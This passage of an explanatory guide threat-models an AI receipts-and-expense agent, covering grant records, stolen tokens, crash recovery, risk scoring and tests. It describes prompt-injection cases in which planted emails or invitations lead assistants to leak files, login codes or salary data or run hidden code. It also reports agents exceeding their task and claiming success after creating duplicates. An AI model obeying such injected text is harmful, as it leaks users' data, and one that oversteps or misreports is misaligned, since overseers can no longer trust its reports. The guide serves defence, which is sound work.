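The finance agent also must submit a reference to a stored result instead of writing its own message to the finance team. That result may contain only a status and totals. The receipts assistant could work similarly, with an upload tool that accepts only references to files it saved from this week's mail. The model would then have no way to select the tax return for upload, so no rule or reviewer would have to recognise it.

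Silverlock also recommends tying each credential to a secret key held by the host, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested one such method in eight cases, including a stolen token and a repeated request, and got the correct result each time. Tying tokens to keys could have made the Drift theft harder, provided the thieves hadn't also stolen the keys.

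Reducing capability also has drawbacks. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work, and that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised. If one enforcement point fails to confirm a change, the agent has to wait or stop. Silverlock reports no tests, so it isn't clear how often this would happen. The model also doesn't solve the case of an agent that serves several people with different rights.

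The two approaches are compatible, as Silverlock says, but reducing capability should come first. An attacker may be able to persuade a reviewer to allow an upload, but the agent still can't upload anything if it has no tool for doing so. Reducing capability works best for predictable jobs such as filing receipts. For a request like "sort out my travel", nobody can list every website and payment in advance, so the agent would need broader access, and a person or an automated reviewer would have to judge more of its actions as they arise.

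## What does a completed threat model look like?

Many people already give agents the kind of access that the receipts assistant has. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers and 29% to cloud storage.

The assistant's threat model starts with its grant records. The records below describe the set-up before any improvements. Their details, and all the figures for the assistant in this section, are illustrative.

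| Field | Mailbox | Documents folder | Expense account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The host at set-up, then a weekly timer | The host at set-up, then a weekly timer | The host at set-up, then a weekly timer |
| Principal | The user | The user | The user, as an employee |
| Resource and operation | Read every message, including login codes | Read and change every file, including the tax return | Do anything the user can do on the site |
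| Purpose | Find this week's work receipts | Save and attach them | File one claim a week |
| Conditions | None | None | None |
| Start | First Friday, on the mail provider's consent page | First Friday, in the host's settings | The user's last login in that browser |
| Expiry | None while the refresh token stays in use | None | Unknown, set by the site |
| Ending events | The user changes jobs or stops claiming | The user changes jobs or stops claiming | The user changes jobs or stops claiming |
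| Surviving work | Messages already in the conversation | Copies already uploaded | Submitted claims |

The row for conditions is the most worrying because only the model's judgement limits which message it opens, which file it uploads and how much it claims. The expense account also needs more attention than its purpose suggests, because the assistant can probably change the bank details for repayments if the site stores them.

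The standing approval needs its own short record. The user gave this approval on the first Friday for filing receipts, and it lasts until they find the setting and turn it off.

### How long the access exists

An agent that runs for four minutes once a week uses its access for about 3.5 hours a year but has it for all 8,760 hours, about 2,500 times as long. At 30 calls a run, one click on "always allow" covers 1,560 calls a year.

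The assistant needs each grant for even less time. It uses the mailbox in 13 of every 30 calls, which comes to about an hour and a half a year if all calls take equally long.

If the mail provider issued a ten-minute permission for each run and no refresh token, the assistant would have access to the mailbox for under nine hours a year. This would help against a thief or a later session, either of which could otherwise use the access between runs. It would do little against a hostile email, because the assistant reads it during the run.

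### An email that contains instructions

The fake invoice could lead the assistant to leak login codes as well as the tax return. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for simulated attacks on agents, includes a case in which one email led an assistant to forward a code from another email.

The requester field shows this threat. It lists only the host and a timer, so a call prompted by a stranger's text has no legitimate requester.

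The user can make three changes without the developer's help:

- Forward receipts from known sellers to a separate mailbox, and connect only that one.
- Keep the receipts in a folder outside Documents, and remove the assistant's access to Documents.
- Give the assistant its own browser profile, logged in only to the expense site.

The host should restrict that browser to the expense site and provide an upload tool that accepts only files saved from this week's receipts. Before each submission, the host should show the user the files, the total and the recipient.

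None of these limits requires software to recognise the hidden instruction. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar case, in which a calendar assistant reads an invitation containing a request for the user's salary details. The enforcement point blocks the salary lookup and the email, because the user asked only for a summary of the week's meetings and the new requests came from untrusted text. The user can review the decision and confirm it, allow the action once or narrow the scope.

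Detecting the instruction is less dependable. Researchers at Salt Labs got Manus, a commercial agent, to run code hidden in an email. According to TechRadar, Manus warned its owner only after running the code. A later patch fixed the flaw.

The remaining risk is that the assistant claims money for a fake invoice that looks like a real receipt, and the user approves the claim.

### A run that exceeds its task

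Even without an attacker, the assistant could include a clinic bill or enter $42.10 as $4,210. *MATRA*, a method for threat modelling agents (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out "unpaid" when it writes the database command, so it cancels paid bookings too and triggers refunds.

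The purpose field would show that a clinic bill doesn't belong in the claim, and the empty conditions field shows that no software would stop the $4,210. The chosen response is to limit each claim to $200 and require receipts to date from the past week. The host asks the user about anything outside those limits. Smaller mistakes remain possible, especially if the user only glances at the confirmation.

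### A later session told to "tidy up my finances"

An agent could reasonably interpret this request as permission to delete old statements, reorganise tax files or claim for forgotten receipts. If the session inherits the assistant's grants, it can do all of this with access the user gave for a different job. The purpose field shows the mismatch, and a start field that records the original instructions shows what has changed.

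Old approvals also help attackers, by up to 35.1 percentage points in the simulated attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran.

The host should therefore tie all the grants to the Friday job and start any other session with none of them. If another session inherited the grants anyway, it would find only receipts in the separate mailbox and folder. But "tidy up" is vague, so the user may still approve overly broad new access.

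### A logout

Signing out of the assistant's app may leave the mail connection, the expense login, the folder permission and the Friday timer in place. The ending-events field shows this, because no software acts on the reasons it lists for ending access.

The response is a shutdown list, which the user writes at set-up while they still remember what they connected. It should cover the timer, the three grants and the assistant's stored data. The remaining risks are an access token that hasn't expired yet and any copies the provider keeps.

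### A crash after the form is sent

If the host crashes before it records a submission, a restarted assistant might file the claim again. This danger is visible in the surviving-work field, which lists submitted claims among the things that outlast a run. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, includes the useful rule that a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process is never evidence that an action didn't happen.

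Checking the expense site before retrying usually works, but it can fail if the check comes too early. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, most of which included a fault such as a lost reply. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, typically because they checked, found nothing and tried again. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported success.

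Li also proves that checking can't always prevent a duplicate. Let δ be the time before the service carries out the original request, and λ the delay before the result becomes visible. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time T if the original request never arrives. The agent will then create a duplicate whenever

δ > T + λ,

because a slow request and a lost one look identical until after it has tried again.

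Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known limit. Waiting two minutes gave the correct result in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds, but waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84% when the delay varied unpredictably up to two hours. Letting agents attach a unique ID to every request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, though an ordinary expense form probably has no place for such an ID.

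Before the browser submits an expense claim, the host should save a record of the attempt. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a system that does this and by default won't repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that suppressing duplicates wasn't enough to establish what had happened, so the software also had to check with the service. An expense claim can wait until Monday, so after a crash the receipts assistant should look for the claim then and ask the user if it isn't there.

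A good rule for the assistant is to file one claim per calendar week and ask the user before filing a second. A rule against repeating any earlier call would be too crude, because two identical bus fares on the same day can both be genuine. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that matching calls by their content could have caught all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have flagged actions the task required in 30 cases. Even with the weekly rule, the user might file a missing claim by hand and then see the original arrive.

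### A stolen refresh token

Someone who steals the refresh token from the company that sells the assistant may be able to read the whole mailbox and reset the passwords of other accounts. The Drift theft is one warning, and an April 2026 breach is another. Vercel said that breach started with a compromised third-party AI tool, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex ITDR*.

The expiry field shows that the token stays valid for as long as it is in use, which is the weakness. The most useful response is the separate mailbox, because the user's other accounts still send their reset links to the main address and someone who steals the token would get mostly receipts. The assistant's developer should also tie the token to a secret key, if the mail provider supports this.

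The user might never learn of a theft and may depend on a company to respond to it. In the Drift case, Google revoked the affected email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace while it investigated.

### Ranking the risks

The table below describes the original set-up. It ranks events with irreversible harm first, then considers how far each event reaches. Likelihood counts least because it is mostly guesswork.

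| Event | Reversible? | Reach | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email with instructions | No, once data has left | Mailbox, Documents and every logged-in site | Guess |
| 2. Stolen refresh token | No | Mailbox and accounts that it can reset | Guess |
| 3. Later session | Partly | All three grants | Guess |
| 4. Logout | Access yes, data already read no | All three grants | Some access almost certainly remains |
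| 5. Run that exceeds its task | Usually, through the employer | Mostly one claim | Guess, but some error in a year is likely |
| 6. Crash after submission | Usually, by withdrawing a claim | One claim | Crash rate is a guess, duplication measured in simulations |

The evidence on hostile emails varies widely. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, an average of 19.6% of attack runs succeeded across the models tested. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites published success rates as high as 98%, but none of its own 140 multi-step attempts against two newer models succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios run by Anthropic, its developer. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the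 time after 15 attempts.

These figures don't measure how often the user will receive such an email. If five arrived in a year and each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 10%. If each had a 19.6% chance, it would be about 66%.

There is even less evidence about agents that exceed their tasks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, but the sources often give very little detail, and a list of incidents can't provide a rate.

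Van hamme and colleagues use a coarse score, which suits this level of uncertainty. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiply the two. An attack may have several necessary parts, with several routes to each. The likelihood of a part is that of its easiest route, and the likelihood of the whole attack is that of its hardest part:

L = min over parts (max over routes).

To steal the tax return, a stranger has to mislead the model and get the file out. In the original set-up, both steps are rated 3, so L is min(3, 3) = 3. With an impact of 3, the risk is 9. The changes lower the rating of every route out to 1 but don't make the model harder to mislead, so L falls to min(3, 1) = 1 and the risk falls to 3.

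The score for Van hamme and colleagues' main example, an OpenClaw agent with access to customer records, also fell from 9 to 3. Cutting off network access for the agent's commands left the score at 9, because the agent could still send data by email or through links in its replies. The score fell only when they also restricted email recipients and filtered those links. They acknowledge that their likelihood ratings rest on expert judgement, so the scores are better for comparing designs than for predicting harm.

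Six events are also only a sample. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), three analysts listed 98 privacy threats for another AI assistant. Only nine relied on the framework's new characteristics for generative AI, so an analyst should expect many familiar privacy problems too.

### Testing the limits

The user should test the limits with harmless files by asking the agent directly for each forbidden action. If they hid the request in an email instead, a refusal might show only that the model had detected the hidden request, which would leave the limit itself untested.

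1. **File an ordinary claim.** The assistant should finish with one confirmation. Surapani and colleagues point out that a system that refuses everything scores perfectly against attacks, so a test should also count legitimate work that fails.
2. **Ask for a forbidden upload.** The user asks the assistant to attach a dummy file from Documents, then to open an unrelated website. The host should block both. If the model declines before making a call, the test has not reached the host's limits.
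3. **Start a new session.** When the user asks it to list the receipts mailbox, it should request access first.
4. **Withdraw access.** The user disconnects the assistant at the mail provider, then asks for the newest receipt immediately and again an hour later. If only the first attempt works, an access token probably outlived the connection. The second must fail. Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO in much the same way.
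5. **Interrupt a submission.** The user closes the host just after it submits a small, genuine claim. After a restart, the expense site should show exactly one claim.

A user can't easily test a stolen token. The developer can copy one to another computer and check that the mail provider rejects it.

### When to review the model again

The user should go through the records and repeat the relevant tests after any of these changes:

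- The assistant gets a new model, tool, skill or set of saved instructions.
- The user changes jobs, or the employer changes its expense site.
- The mail filter starts forwarding new kinds of message, or the user registers another account with the receipts address.
- An update changes the host's permission settings.
- A test fails, an unexplained claim appears, or a company that holds one of the tokens reports a breach.

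A yearly reminder would help catch changes that the user missed. Surapani and colleagues suggest that software could detect some of these changes by tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory. The fingerprint would have to leave out routine notes, or an assistant that saves a note after each weekly run would need a new authorisation every week.

### Comparison with a published checklist

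In a 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues list eight questions to answer before deploying an agent and ask for evidence, such as a log or test result, for each answer. The table shortens the questions and gives the answers a user could expect after making the changes above.

| Question | Receipts assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Can the system trace important actions to a named person? | Partly: the expense site can't distinguish the user from the assistant |
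| 2. Is a sub-agent's authority written down and narrower than its parent's? | Not applicable until the user adds a scan reader |
| 3. Does sending data after reading untrusted text require an extra check? | Yes |
| 4. Does cancelling a task stop calls already under way? | No: a submitted claim goes ahead |
| 5. Does any permission depend on the model being truthful about its intent? | To some extent: the host relies on the model to identify receipts |
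| 6. Can a non-expert understand what they are approving? | Probably: the confirmation shows the files, total and recipient |
| 7. Can the user contest an action afterwards? | Partly: the host's log must link each file to its email |
| 8. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task needs? | Much less than before, because the upload tool accepts only this week's receipts |

According to Surapani and colleagues, most deployments don't yet have satisfactory answers to questions 5 and 8. The grant records could easily fail to show the problem in question 8, because each record covers one grant and the tax return leaks through two. The records also have no field for contesting an action.

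The checklist also has gaps. It doesn't cover a stolen token, old approvals in a later session, or a repeated claim after a crash, all of which the grant records helped to reveal. An analyst could fill in the records first, then use the checklist to examine how the grants work together.
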